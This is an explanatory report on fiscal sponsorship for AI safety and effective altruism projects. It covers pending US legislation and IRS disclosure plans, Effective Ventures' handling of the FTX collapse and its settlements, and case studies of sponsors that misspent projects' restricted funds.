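Representative Lloyd Smucker, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act on 16 July 2026. Six days later, the House Ways and Means Committee voted 23 to 15 on the bill, with Republicans in favour and Democrats against (*Votes of the Committee*, 2026). Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate bill with matching text (U.S. Senate, *Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026*, 2026).

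Under the House Ways and Means Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9721* (2026), a host would report five things about each arrangement:

- the name of each party, except individuals
- the amount it transferred or made available that year
- the activities the money paid for
- the principal officer who manages the arrangement for the host
- the dates on which the arrangement began and ended

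Nonprofit Law Blog's *HR 9721* (2026) concludes that the definition covers Models A and L but probably not Model C. Rethink Priorities and Ashgro would then have to report most of their outside projects, while Manifund, which makes grants to separate recipients, might have nothing new to disclose. Even a Model A project could fall outside the main definition, which requires the host to ask the public for money for the project. The evaluators have one private donor, so their host could argue that it never asked the public for money. The bill requires Treasury to write regulations clarifying which arrangements count.

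The bill would also tax an "improper conduit arrangement", in which a charity collects money for a particular person or organisation without tax exemption and fails to exercise discretion and control over its use. An example would be a host that receives $200,000 from a donor for a named independent researcher and passes it on without reviewing the work or keeping any power to stop the payment.

| Who pays | Rate | Tax on $200,000 |
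|---|---|---|
| The host, on the transfer | 20% | $40,000 |
| A manager who knowingly agreed to it | 5%, up to $10,000 | $10,000 |
| The host, if it does not correct the transfer in time | 100% | A further $200,000 |
| A manager who then refuses to agree to the correction | 50%, up to $20,000 | $20,000 |

To correct the transfer, the host would have to recover as much of the money as possible and take any further steps Treasury required. If it did neither, it would owe $240,000 in tax on money it no longer had. The first $40,000 tax alone is almost three times the $14,000 the host would have earned from a 7% fee. The donor would also lose the deduction. The limits on managers' taxes apply to the whole arrangement, so several managers would share one $10,000 bill. However, the IRS could collect all of it from any one of them.

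The committee softened the bill slightly before it voted. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of the Chairman's Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) explains that the 20% tax now applies only to money "knowingly transferred". A manager must know that the arrangement is an improper conduit, but the unclear wording might let the tax apply to a host that knew only that it was making the transfer. The IRS can already revoke the exemption of a charity that acts as a conduit, but the agency might use a 20% tax more readily because revocation is so severe.

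The main example cited by supporters of the Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act is Alliance for Global Justice, a charity that sponsored Samidoun. In October 2024 Treasury designated Samidoun as a sham charity that raised money for a terrorist organisation. The House Ways and Means Committee says the sponsor never had to list Samidoun on its Form 990. According to Ripon Advance's *Smucker-led Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act heads to full House* (2026), Smucker, who leads the bill, accepts that the vast majority of sponsors act responsibly but argues that a generous tax benefit should come with public accountability.

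Nonprofit Law Blog objects that the definition could cover ordinary charities whose funders can end a grant for a particular programme. It calls the reporting "enormously costly and burdensome" and suspects a political attempt to target a few dozen organisations. Adler & Colvin (2026) report that sector leaders want Congress to withdraw the bill and rework it with them.

The objection to the definition is stronger than the one about cost, at least for AI safety hosts. A host with eight projects should already have every item on the list in its accounts and contracts, though a general sponsor with 600 would have much more to compile. Researchers who test models for dangerous capabilities may not want the name of whoever runs the work published. The bill's text seems to call for the name of someone who acts for the host, but Adler & Colvin read it as the person leading the project. But publication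 would finally let funders and new teams see how many projects a host has and how much money each received.

The conduit tax would matter most to hosts that make quick grants to named people. EY's *House Ways and Means Committee advances legislation on exempt-organization transparency* (2026) says sponsors may need to review their arrangements and keep records that prove their control. For a host like Manifund, that would mean keeping a dated record of who checked each grant and, ideally, examples of grants it refused.

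### The SPONSOR Act

The U.S. Senate bill *Stop Proxy Organizations Nurturing Subversive Operations and Riots Act* (S. 3942, 2026) would make a charity that uses tax-deductible gifts to fund a fiscal sponsorship bear "any criminal liability related to or arising from" it. The charity would also bear civil liability for three kinds of conduct: aiding international terrorism, using force, threats or obstruction against people exercising constitutional rights, and using force, threats or blockades to stop the movement of goods. Senators Ted Cruz and Ted Budd introduced the bill on 26 February 2026, and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a House version.

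*Sens. Cruz, Budd, Rep. Moran Introduce Bill*, from Senator Ted Cruz's office, argues that well-funded organisations use fiscal sponsorship to pay for violent protests without having to answer for them. The bill presumes that the host is responsible for making sure its money is used lawfully, but allows a defence based on due diligence and reasonable oversight.

*Senator Cruz's proposed legislation threatens fiscal sponsorship of charitable activities* (2026), by the president of a fiscal sponsor, responds that Model A hosts already answer for their projects, and that the real change would be under Model C, where a host would become liable for the acts of a separate organisation. It also argues that the bill removes the usual need to prove that an accomplice knew of a crime and intended to help, and leaves the host to prove that it was careful. The bill's text supports much of this criticism.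 The civil part covers a narrow list of acts, but the criminal part has no list and does not mention knowledge or intent.

Most AI safety research has nothing to do with terrorism or blockades, so the civil part would rarely matter to hosts such as Ashgro, but it could matter to a host that funds protests. If members of a separately incorporated group blocked lorries carrying chips to a data centre, the group's sponsor could be liable unless it had supervised the group carefully. The criminal part could affect research hosts. If a Model C grantee broke into a company's computers to show that the company's AI system was insecure, the host could face charges for a crime it knew nothing about. A cautious host might respond by refusing activists and security researchers, or by monitoring its grantees so closely that Model C lost much of its appeal.

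### Treasury's plans for Form 990

Treasury could require much of the same disclosure without a new law. On 23 April 2026 it announced that the IRS would revise Form 990 to get clearer information about government grants and contracts and about fiscal sponsorship. The announcement did not include the new questions, according to EY's *Treasury announces pending Form 990 revisions amid push for greater transparency* (2026). Treasury described fiscal sponsorship as longstanding and lawful, but fears that some organisations use it to hide where money comes from and how they spend it.

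Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026) lists reporting on fiscal sponsorship among 121 projects for the year to September 2027. Officials intend to work on the listed projects, but Treasury can still change the plan. The list also includes new regulations on expenditure responsibility, under the heading of reducing burdens. If those regulations made it easier for foundations to fund organisations that are not public charities, some AI safety teams would have less need of a host.

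Treasury says it will publish proposed regulations and invite comments before changing the form. Covington (2026) expects the process to take several years. In the last major redesign, the IRS published a draft in June 2007, finished the new form in summer 2008 and phased it in over three years.

Defining fiscal sponsorship may be the hardest part. Bloomberg Government's *Nonprofits Fear Drop in Charity Work After New Trump Policy* (2026) quotes a Treasury lawyer as saying that the IRS would define the term for the first time and that even practitioners might not agree on what it means. Sponsors told the outlet that a poor definition could discourage legitimate projects and that there is little evidence of widespread abuse. The IRS may also struggle to use the information it collects, since its division for exempt organisations lost almost 30% of its staff in 2025.

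Officials were considering a separate question asking whether any of a charity's officers, directors or trustees had been convicted of fraud, other financial crimes or support for terrorism in the past ten years. Nonprofit Brief's *The IRS May Ask Your 990 About Leaders' Criminal Convictions* (2026) said in late August that officials had not formally proposed it. As described, the question would cover the host's leaders but probably not the director of a Model A project, who would normally be an employee of the host rather than an officer.

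## What happened to the projects of Effective Ventures after FTX collapsed?

Effective Ventures is the clearest example of a host whose projects all suffered because one donor failed. It consisted of two charities that hosted about a dozen projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. One of its donors was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Effective Ventures stayed solvent. It paid FTX's bankruptcy estate as much as it had received from FTX in 2022, then chose to make its projects independent and wind down.

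### Two charities and about a dozen projects

Effective Ventures started in 2011 as a legal home for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. It was originally called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a name now used by one of its projects, which runs conferences and supports local groups.

By November 2022, Effective Ventures hosted eleven projects and three independent researchers. BlueDot Impact taught courses on AI safety, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studied how institutions should handle AI. The others included Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors; the magazine *Asterisk*; and Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that hosted educational events.

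Effective Ventures Foundation (EV UK) was a charity in England and Wales, and Effective Ventures Foundation USA (EV US) was a 501(c)(3) public charity. Together they let a project employ people and raise tax-deductible donations in both countries. According to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025), EV UK was the sole member of EV US until December 2022. The sole member of a nonprofit corporation can usually appoint its board, so the two charities were less independent of each other before that date than after it.

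Each charity had its own board but no chief executive, so volunteer trustees made the executive decisions for the projects. Zach Robinson, who became interim chief executive of EV US in January 2023, put the projects' combined budget at more than $100 million.

EV's administration had not kept up with this growth. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the regulator's report on EV UK, found that the charity had no dedicated finance team until 2022, and that staff neither followed its financial policies nor reviewed them regularly as its income grew. The only in-house lawyer started in July 2022 and covered all the projects operating in the UK. EV US had nobody in that role full-time. The charities also had no policy for dealing with a project that ran out of money or endangered the others.

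The projects were legally part of their hosts, as under Model A, but outsiders often treated them as separate organisations. In *CEA disambiguation*, an online discussion from December 2022, a commenter objected that "there is just one org" and that any complaint about a project was really a complaint about Effective Ventures. The commenter overlooked the second charity but was right that the projects were not separate organisations.

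### The ties to FTX

FTX gave mainly through the FTX Foundation and its Future Fund. EV UK trustee Nick Beckstead was the foundation's chief executive, and another trustee, Will MacAskill, was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Charity Commission found that it could be unclear whether they were acting for the charity or for the foundation. EV UK did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before the collapse.

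The two charities received $26.8 million from FTX and its foundation in 2022, and had counted on millions more in later years. According to one summary of FTX's court filing, most of the money that went to EV US was for CEA and Longview Philanthropy. Another $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for teenagers, with about $750,000 each for Giving What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker. GovAI and BlueDot Impact are not on that list, but it leaves out the smaller sum that went to EV UK.

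### How the collapse affected every project

The first problem was that in 2022 some projects had spent grants that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, and the money never arrived. The charities still owed the projects' staff and suppliers. In effect, these projects had been spending unrestricted money that Effective Ventures had not allocated to any project. Robinson called this "a clear mistake".

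The second was the risk of clawback. US bankruptcy law lets an estate recover some payments a company made in the years before it failed, to repay its creditors. Gifts are especially vulnerable because the company got nothing of similar value in return. If the company was insolvent when it made the gift, the recipient may have to return the money, even if they acted honestly and knew nothing about any fraud.

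Suppose FTX had given the four evaluators their $500,000 through a Model A host, and they had spent $400,000 on salaries before the bankruptcy. The estate would claim $500,000 from the host, which was the legal recipient, but only $100,000 would remain in the project's fund. If the host could not use other projects' restricted grants, it would need to cover the remaining $400,000 from its own reserves or find another donor to pay. A host with a $300,000 reserve would be $100,000 short, and its other projects could lose their payroll and bank account because of a gift to a different project.

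The £3.3 million and $300,000 that EV UK still held from FTX and its affiliates might also have been the proceeds of crime. EV UK set this money aside, then asked the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering", which protects people who need to deal with property they suspect is criminal. Without this defence, even moving the money might have been an offence.

The crisis also took up most of the leaders' time. EV UK appointed Howie Lempel as interim chief executive in November 2022, and Robinson joined EV US two months later. Even then, both boards met for an hour twice a week for many months. Robinson found that he spent little time on matters directly about FTX, such as the settlement, and much more on finding trustees and executives. The charities were also answering a regulator, rewriting the relationship between their two boards and investigating reports, unrelated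 to FTX, of sexual misconduct by an EV UK trustee. Projects that needed a contract checked or a policy changed had to compete with this work for the same few people's time.

### The communications policy

From November 2022, staff and board members of both charities needed central approval for any public statement related to FTX, including forum posts and podcast interviews. The rule applied to every project, so a GovAI researcher would have needed permission to write about how FTX's failure would affect funding for AI policy, whether or not GovAI had received FTX money.

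Outside lawyers had strongly advised the charities that public statements were risky, since the estate's lawyers could use a careless or mistaken remark in a claim. All the projects would then share the cost of a statement that only one of them wanted to make. Mistakes were also easy to make, as the charities took some time to work out even how much FTX money they had. The money was split between the two charities, some was already gone, and some had never arrived.

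Legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers out of court, made it harder to explain any of this to staff. Privilege covers less in the UK than in the US, where lawsuits are more common. Information that the two charities shared might therefore have had only the UK's weaker protection in a US lawsuit. The Charity Commission's inquiry gave EV UK another reason for caution. Effective Ventures said that giving updates during the inquiry was "legally complicated".

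The charities loosened the policy slightly in late December 2022. From February 2023, staff needed approval only for comments about Effective Ventures' legal structure or its relationship with FTX. By 2024, the restriction covered the legal structure and the details and legal implications of the settlements. But management explained these changes badly, and some staff stayed silent because they were afraid or unsure what they could say.

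Critics had good reason to complain about how little Effective Ventures said publicly. MacAskill tried several times to publish something about FTX, but the charity's lawyers strongly advised against allowing it. Two board members planned to explain the policy publicly but resigned first, and Robinson then put their drafts aside for more urgent work. After the settlements, a forum user was "surprised and disappointed" that nobody had answered a question about whether Effective Ventures would continue to exist, and said "we don't know yet" would have been a useful answer. Robinson (2023), in *EV updates*, replied on 29 January 2024, nearly seven weeks after the announcement, that the charities' eventual legal status was unclear.

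Robinson later agreed with much of the criticism. He thinks the policy made it much harder for the movement to understand what had happened, hurt many people connected with the charities, and reduced trust in leading figures. When managers pressed the outside lawyers to explain their advice, it often turned out to be too broad. He remains unsure whether a strict policy was a mistake overall, because it may have prevented lawsuits and costlier settlements.

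A blanket rule was easier to defend in November 2022, when the charities did not know the facts, than months later. They were slow to narrow it partly because they were poorly prepared. Robinson recommends that organisations get simple advice on privilege before a crisis, in every country where they work. A host could also tell projects, before they join, when it may restrict what they say and who can lift the restriction.

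### The settlements

In November 2023, FTX asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve a settlement under which EV US would pay more than $22.5 million (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). The following month, Effective Ventures announced that EV US and EV UK had both settled and had paid a total of $26,786,503. EV UK paid $4,246,503 of this, so EV US paid about $22.54 million, or 84%.

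The total equalled everything the charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. EV US had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, which the estate agreed not to pursue, so EV US repaid about 89% of the FTX money in dispute. The older claims were probably weaker. The 2018 payments were more than four years old when FTX failed, which can make a payment too old to recover legally, and it would have been harder to prove that Alameda Research, FTX's affiliated trading firm, was already insolvent then.

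It is less clear why EV US did not try to negotiate a discount on the 2022 money. A forum commenter who read the court papers thought EV US probably had no workable defence. EV US may also have worried about how it would look for a charity to keep money from a fraud while FTX's customers waited to be repaid. EV UK decided to settle after taking independent legal advice, and the Charity Commission did not take part in the negotiations.

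The other projects' donations did not pay for the settlements. Effective Ventures said that all the money either had come from FTX originally or had been "allocated to pay the settlement with the knowledge and support of their original donor", though its announcement does not name those donors. The donors' support was fortunate, because most of the charities' money probably could not be used this way. In June 2024 EV UK had net funds of £43.3 million, but its free reserves, which exclude restricted and designated funds and fixed assets, were negative £1.3 million. A host with no such donor might have had to choose between fighting the estate in court and closing.

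Not every host has settled. Piancey (2026), in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*, reports that FTX sued Manifold Markets in 2024 for the return of $508,000. Manifold Markets had applied to the FTX Future Fund in March 2022 for $500,000 to set up a charity, the one that now runs Manifund. In July 2025 FTX added the charity to the lawsuit and raised its demand to at least $1,508,000. The case was still open in September 2026, almost four years after the bankruptcy. (Ellison, whom Manifund has hired, was the head of Alameda Research.)

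### What the investigations found

The boards hired the law firm Mintz to investigate Effective Ventures' relationship with FTX. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. They finished in September 2023 and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including trustees and project leaders, knew about the criminal fraud for which a court later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees, one and a half times the evaluators' grant, plus staff time.

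This finding covers only whether people knew about the fraud. People can miss warning signs, or depend too much on a donor they like, without knowing that the donor is committing fraud. Effective Ventures acknowledged that knowledge of crime "isn't the only concern", but published no further details, because they could reveal what people had said in confidence and waive legal privilege.

The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry into EV UK on 19 December 2022 and published its report on 22 May 2024. The inquiry covered the safety of the charity's assets and how its trustees governed it, including their conflicts of interest.

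The Charity Commission concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's assets after the collapse. It found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX Foundation's money or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests. But it also found that trustees and staff had received no formal training on conflicts of interest, and that the lack of a formal process for identifying conflicts had exposed the charity to risk. The Commission found that the new safeguarding policies needed more work too, and gave the trustees formal advice in January 2024.

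Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report, saying it had "found no wrongdoing". That is a reasonable summary of how the trustees behaved after the bankruptcy, but it leaves out the weak controls before it. The Commission's public comments also focused mostly on the trustees' response. Its head of investigations said in a press release that they had moved quickly to protect assets and resolve conflicts, and that the charity was "on a surer footing for the future". The inquiry did not consider EV US, which had received most of the money.

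Several people called for a broader investigation. One of them, Rob Bensinger, asked on the movement's main forum why nobody had carried one out and published a post-mortem. Supporters hoped an investigation would identify anyone who should no longer hold power and help rebuild trust. It might also show which habits in the movement had made it easier for FTX to do harm.

Robinson decided against an investigation. He argued that the people with useful information had legal and reputational reasons to keep quiet, and would probably speak only if the investigator promised to keep the details confidential. A report without those details would not convince the sceptics. He also thought that an insider would lack credibility, that an outsider might misunderstand the movement, and that the money and staff time could do more good elsewhere.

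Robinson's argument is fairly strong against trying to establish what each person knew, but weaker against studying how the organisations worked. His account of the unpaid promises, the lack of executives and the communications policy was useful without blaming individuals, and an outsider could have collected similar accounts from project leaders. He also had an interest in the decision, since he ran both EV US and CEA, two of the organisations an investigator would have examined.

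### The reforms

Both boards changed completely after the collapse, for reasons that included burnout, recusals, the misconduct investigation and disagreements with the movement's leaders. Companies House's *EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION (UK)* shows that Beckstead left the UK board in August 2023 and MacAskill in September. Two more trustees left in March 2024, and the only trustee who remained from before the summer 2023 departures had joined that May. One new trustee stayed for less than six weeks. The roles were hard to fill because they were demanding and publicly visible, and candidates could not see the confidential legal advice before they joined.

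The table shows the main reforms and how much each would probably help if another large donor failed.

| Problem in 2022 | Reform | Likely effect in a similar crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Projects spent money that donors had only promised | Rules on when a project may spend, and a minimum reserve for each project | Smaller losses for the host |
| Little evidence of active checks on donors | Background checks on anyone likely to give more than $50,000 | Probably none if the fraud was still secret |
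| Trustees had roles at a major donor | Written declarations of interests, and a request for disclosures at every vote | Clearer decisions |
| Boards acted as executives | Chief executives and larger finance and legal teams | A faster response |

The minimum reserve, or "runway", is meant to give a project time to close properly when its funding stops. The evaluators, for example, spend about $41,700 a month. If their host required three months' runway, they would have to find more money or start closing once their balance fell to $125,000, nine months into the year. They would be less free to keep operating in the hope of a late grant, but the host would not have to pay their last salaries from its own reserve.

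The $50,000 threshold for donor checks was less than 0.1% of the charities' funding in 2023. Effective Ventures also keeps a list of people whose money it will not accept, and at least one project decided not to approach a donor because of the new process. But Robinson doubts that these checks would have exposed FTX. The screening service relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, so it can easily miss an undiscovered fraud. He thinks exposing FTX would have required at least an expert audit of the exchange, which a charity has no power to demand.

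A forum commenter pointed out that FTX could have caused a crisis without committing fraud. Ether, a major cryptocurrency, lost about 60% of its market value in the year to November 2022, and even an honest exchange might have cut its donations sharply in such a market. EV UK now converts cryptocurrency gifts into ordinary money on receipt, but this doesn't protect grants that a donor has promised for later years. EV UK also remained dependent on one donor, Open Philanthropy (a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving), which provided most of its funding in the year to June 2025.

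Robinson also concluded that organisations in the movement undervalue professional experience, especially in law and finance. Two people who had tried to test this against Effective Ventures' record at least partly disagreed. One had listed the major problems they knew of and found that outside experts had done better than insiders about as often as they had done worse. Robinson replied that the movement should still value expertise more than it had, though not in every role.

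### Why the boards closed the charities

In November 2023, EV UK's trustees decided that all their projects should become independent, and the two charities announced the plan together the next month. They would take on no new projects. Most existing projects had said they wanted to leave.

Robinson's main reason was that the reforms could not separate the projects' legal risks, and the charities' large combined funds made them an attractive target for lawsuits. Every shared policy was also a compromise, because some projects wanted to speak openly and had strong ties to effective altruism, while others had little public presence and did not want to be part of the movement. Effective Ventures had never told projects when they joined how much risk it would accept, so the stricter rules after 2022 surprised them.

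Wytham Abbey shows how one project could affect the reputation of the others. EV UK bought the house in April 2022 with £17 million from Open Philanthropy, none of which came from cryptocurrency, but the headline of Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) still connects the house with the FTX affair. GovAI belonged to the charity described in the headline, although its researchers had no say in the purchase.

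The other main reason was the difficulty of supervising the projects. The trustees worked far more hours than most charity trustees do, but each project still got less attention than its own board would have given it. Every important decision also involved two boards and two chief executives in different countries. Robinson thought that a new host could avoid this structure, and that starting again would be better than repairing an organisation with so much history.

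Some of these reasons, particularly the shared liability, apply to any Model A host with many projects, but others were specific to Effective Ventures. A smaller host whose projects all do similar research would have fewer arguments about publicity, and one that had a single board and an executive from the start would not have had to build its management during a crisis.

Closing also had costs, because each project now had to run its own administration. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) records a $460,000 grant to EV UK for CEA's move alone and a second grant to EV US for the same purpose. At the time, Robinson expected that leaving would not greatly reduce what the projects achieved.

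Several project leaders told Robinson during the crisis that joining Effective Ventures had still been the right choice, and outside organisations kept asking to join. The leaders were speaking to an executive of their own host, so their statements are weaker evidence than an anonymous survey would be. Their view is plausible, though, because a team that had started quickly under Effective Ventures in 2018 would have had four years of work to weigh against one very bad year. The head of Giving What We Can later thanked Effective Ventures' staff for helping the organisation leave with sound policies and systems, but agreed that the communications policy had real downsides.

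Robinson still thinks that hosting "can be good, but it should be done correctly", and that it would probably be good if someone responsible set up a new host for the effective altruism movement. He also suggests that teams look at hosts outside the movement, which they may not consider carefully enough.

### The legal status of the two charities

In December 2023, both charities expected all their projects to leave within one to two years, but the charities lasted longer than that. By April 2025, several projects had left, including 80,000 Hours and GovAI, but the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and EA Funds, a grantmaking project, remained. CEA's *EA Funds and CEA are merging* set a target of 1 July 2025 for the two to leave as one organisation. They missed it, and CEA's report on 2025, *Building sustainable momentum*, listed the delay among the organisation's challenges.

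EV UK was still a registered charity with three trustees in July 2026, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity overview EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION*. It had 68 employees in the year to June 2025. Companies House showed no application to dissolve the company as of May 2026. EV UK's latest accounts, filed in February 2026, describe EV US as a separate 501(c)(3) public charity that works closely with EV UK.

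EV UK's income fell from £31.7 million to £12.1 million in the year to June 2025. At least five projects, including Giving What We Can, left during that year and would have taken their fundraising with them. The headline of UKTN's *Effective altruism charity sees funding plummet after imprisonment of major donor* (2025) had linked an earlier fall to FTX. In June 2025, the charity had £17.8 million in net funds and enough net current assets to cover about twelve months of operating costs. Its accountants no longer treat it as a going concern solely because the trustees intend to close it "in 2026 or beyond".

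## What happens to projects' money when a host runs out of cash?

A host can fail because its managers spend projects' grants on the host's own salaries or on other projects, even if it faces no lawsuit and loses no large donor. Its books may still list every grant in full after the money is gone. The projects often find out only when the host misses a payroll.

No AI safety host appears to have lost projects' money by running out of cash. Effective Ventures came closest when some of its projects spent grants that FTX had promised but never paid, though it stayed solvent. But several AI safety hosts are only a few years old, and Form 990 does not list each project's balance, so a shortfall could exist without outsiders knowing. Most evidence about how hosts run out of cash comes from other fields.

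### How a host spends money that belongs to projects

A host can keep all its projects' money in one bank account and record in its books how much belongs to each. Sharing an account is not in itself misuse, and it avoids opening dozens of separate ones. But the bank will make any payment that the total balance covers, so only the host's own controls stop it from paying one project's rent with another project's grant.

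The temptation to spend one project's money on another often comes from public grants. Many government agencies pay in arrears, so a project spends first, sends in its receipts and waits for the money. A host with reserves or a credit line can cover the wages in the meantime, but a host with neither may use whatever is in the account. If the agency pays in full, the host can replace what it used, but if the agency rejects some of the receipts, a shortfall remains.

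Managers may also use projects' money to meet the host's payroll and tell themselves it is a loan. The lawyer Gene Takagi, in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Stipulated Judgment Against Fiscal Sponsor for Misspending Donations* (2022), advises hosts not to "borrow" from restricted funds for general operations. His 2025 slides for sponsors mention two less obvious drains on cash: projects that spend more than they raise, and the unused holiday pay a host owes if several employees leave at once.

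Suppose a host's books list $1 million for its projects, but its bank account holds $300,000. The table shows one way this could happen.

| Where the $1 million is | Amount | Chance of getting it back |
|---|---|---|
| In the bank | $300,000 | Available now |
| Spent on a project that a city will reimburse | $250,000 | Good, if the city accepts the receipts |
| Spent by projects that overdrew their balances | $150,000 | Poor, unless they raise more money |
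| Spent on the host's own salaries and rent | $300,000 | Only from future fees or gifts |

If the host has no other assets or debts, its balance sheet shows $550,000 of assets (its cash and what the city owes it) against $1 million restricted to projects. Its unrestricted net assets, or what would be left after setting aside the projects' money, are therefore −$450,000.

Suppose $250,000 of the $1 million belongs to the four evaluators, who are halfway through their grant. That would cover six months of their costs. If the host closed and divided its cash in proportion to the projects' balances, they would receive $75,000, which would cover less than two months. They would get another $62,500 if the city later paid in full.

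The host could carry on in this condition for years. If its projects spend $100,000 a month and donors send $100,000 a month, the bank balance stays at $300,000 and the host pays every bill on time. It runs into trouble when donations slow down, or when a project with a $350,000 balance asks to leave. By then it may be too late to earn the money back. With a surplus of $30,000 a year from its fees, the host would need 15 years to make up $450,000.

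### The International Humanities Center

The International Humanities Center, a Californian host founded in 2003, sponsored more than 200 projects, mostly small activist groups, for a 10% fee. According to Nonprofit Quarterly (2012), one project in Panama normally received its money the same day until May 2011, when payments began to take two or three weeks. On 15 December the host's executive director wrote to some projects that the host had a large deficit and asked for time to rebuild, but a month later he wrote that it would close. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that he told one project director the host owed $1 million or more and had only $10,000.

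The accounts had shown signs of a problem much earlier. The host seems to have had no outside audit before 2008, although its revenue had passed $2 million in 2006 and California requires audits of charities above that level. When auditors separated the restricted money from the rest, they found that unrestricted net assets were about −$300,000 at the start of 2008 and −$614,000 at the end.

At the end of 2009, the host had about $456,000 in cash and savings, but $1.55 million was restricted to projects. That is 29 cents for each restricted dollar, almost the same ratio as in the example above. Grants that donors had promised but not yet paid may explain some of the gap. Even so, a project that compared the two figures would have had good reason to ask questions well before the letters arrived.

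The cause is less clear. Nonprofit Quarterly reports unconfirmed allegations that an investment scam involving a staff member cost the host hundreds of thousands of dollars. The director blamed several things, including the cost of a three-year IRS audit. A foundation grant of about $15 million that he had hoped for never came. He also wrote that the host had used all funds to benefit the projects and "to maintain IHCenter and its tax-exempt status". This is a weak defence, because only the 10% fee was meant for maintaining the host.

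Forty-five projects listed losses of more than $890,000. Afghan Women's Mission, which funds schools and a clinic, accounted for $404,967 of this. These figures were uncertain because most projects knew their balances only from the host's statements. By May 2012, five months after the first letter, none of the project leaders the magazine had contacted had heard of any progress towards repayment. The magazine thought the money was probably gone for good, because the federal government had a tax lien on the host and the City of Los Angeles might also make a claim.

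### The San Francisco Parks Alliance

The San Francisco Parks Alliance raised private money for city parks and was the fiscal sponsor of 80 to 90 neighbourhood groups. It closed in June 2025, after 53 years. According to Mission Local (2025), its board chair had disclosed in an email that the Alliance had misspent at least $3.8 million of restricted money. In July its last chief executive confirmed to the city's supervisors that the Alliance owed at least $5.4 million.

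The host's public tax returns showed the decline. The Potrero View reports that net assets fell from almost $30 million in 2019 to about −$500,000 in June 2024, with a loss in each of five years. A former supervisor said that the city received these returns every year, and asked why nobody had warned the neighbourhood groups. Most of the groups were informal residents' associations that would have had little reason to read a charity's tax return.

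The groups noticed late payments. The leader of one was waiting for $26,000 in reimbursements when senior managers told her that there were no cash-flow problems and that a new finance team had caused the delay, according to The Ingleside Light. The city's parks department heard much the same and concluded that the difficulties were administrative. But the chief executive had told a donor in June 2024 that the organisation was "cash poor". The organisation did not admit to the department until April 2025 that it had been using restricted money for operating costs.

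The Alliance's leaders told large donors about the crisis but not the groups. At the July hearing, Mission Local reported, the former treasurer said they had feared donations would stop if people knew how serious it was. They were right, and a host that might still save itself has a reason to avoid panic. But because of the secrecy, people kept giving money to an organisation that could not account for what it already had. One local donor gave $27,500 for a hillside staircase in early 2025, and got it back only because he read the news and asked. The treasurer said that groups had been repaid any money that arrived after 1 June 2024, but he could not name a group that had been, and several groups disputed the claim.

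Friends of Franklin Square Park lost $148,406 and could no longer afford snacks for its volunteers. The director of Sutro Stewards said the group had close to $200,000 in reserves with the Alliance (Pena, 2025, *SF nonprofit subpoenaed after community groups report millions in donation money missing*). Carolina Green Space lost nothing because it had moved to another host in 2023, after finding the 15% fee high and the frequent changes of contact frustrating.

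The Alliance hired a firm to wind up its affairs, and the firm asked at least one group to submit any claim by 1 December 2025, about six months after the closure. Local donors also raised millions of dollars for the affected groups, and a new fund run by a third party was to pay out the money. It is unclear how much each group has received.

### The Federation of Neighborhood Centers

Philadelphia's Federation of Neighborhood Centers failed a few months later. Advisers recommended that it copy the relief effort in San Francisco. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Philly nonprofit lost $426,000 meant for small neighborhood organizations* describes that effort without naming the San Francisco sponsor, but the details fit the Parks Alliance.

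The Federation's revenue had grown sixfold, from $774,000 in 2019 to $4.76 million in 2023, and its controls had not kept up. Staff did not always collect receipts. They let projects draw cheques for money they did not have, and sent out balance statements that were old or wrong. The Federation's new chief executive blamed poor management and denied any embezzlement. In WHYY's *We have to save ourselves*, he also said that many of the projects had grants paid in arrears, which strained the Federation's cash.

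Lil' Filmmakers, which teaches young people to make films, believed it had $170,000 in its account. In March 2025, the Federation failed to pay the group's studio rent. It eventually paid the rent and late fees, and the founder assumed this was a one-off mistake. Five months later, the Federation missed the group's payroll, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A nonprofit thought it had $170,000 in the bank*. The Federation's new chief executive then froze all outgoing payments, which helped him find out how much money was left but stopped even solvent projects from paying their staff. In November, the Federation announced that it would end its sponsorship programme on 31 December.

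Social Impact Commons, which supports fiscal sponsors, reviewed the books and found that 24 active projects had lost a total of $426,081. A campaign by former projects puts the loss at $719,812 across 62 organisations. The figures may differ partly because the review counted only active projects, and 39 of the 104 projects on the Federation's list had closed or become defunct. Another 34 had moved to new hosts or become independent. One group, Ones Up, which had been running programmes worth roughly $800,000, closed permanently.

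Philly Bridge & Jawn, a youth cooking programme, left its host early enough to recover all its money. Its director had asked for the records behind a grant report and received two sets of figures, ten minutes apart, that did not match. The group ended its contract in January 2025 but did not receive its money until May.

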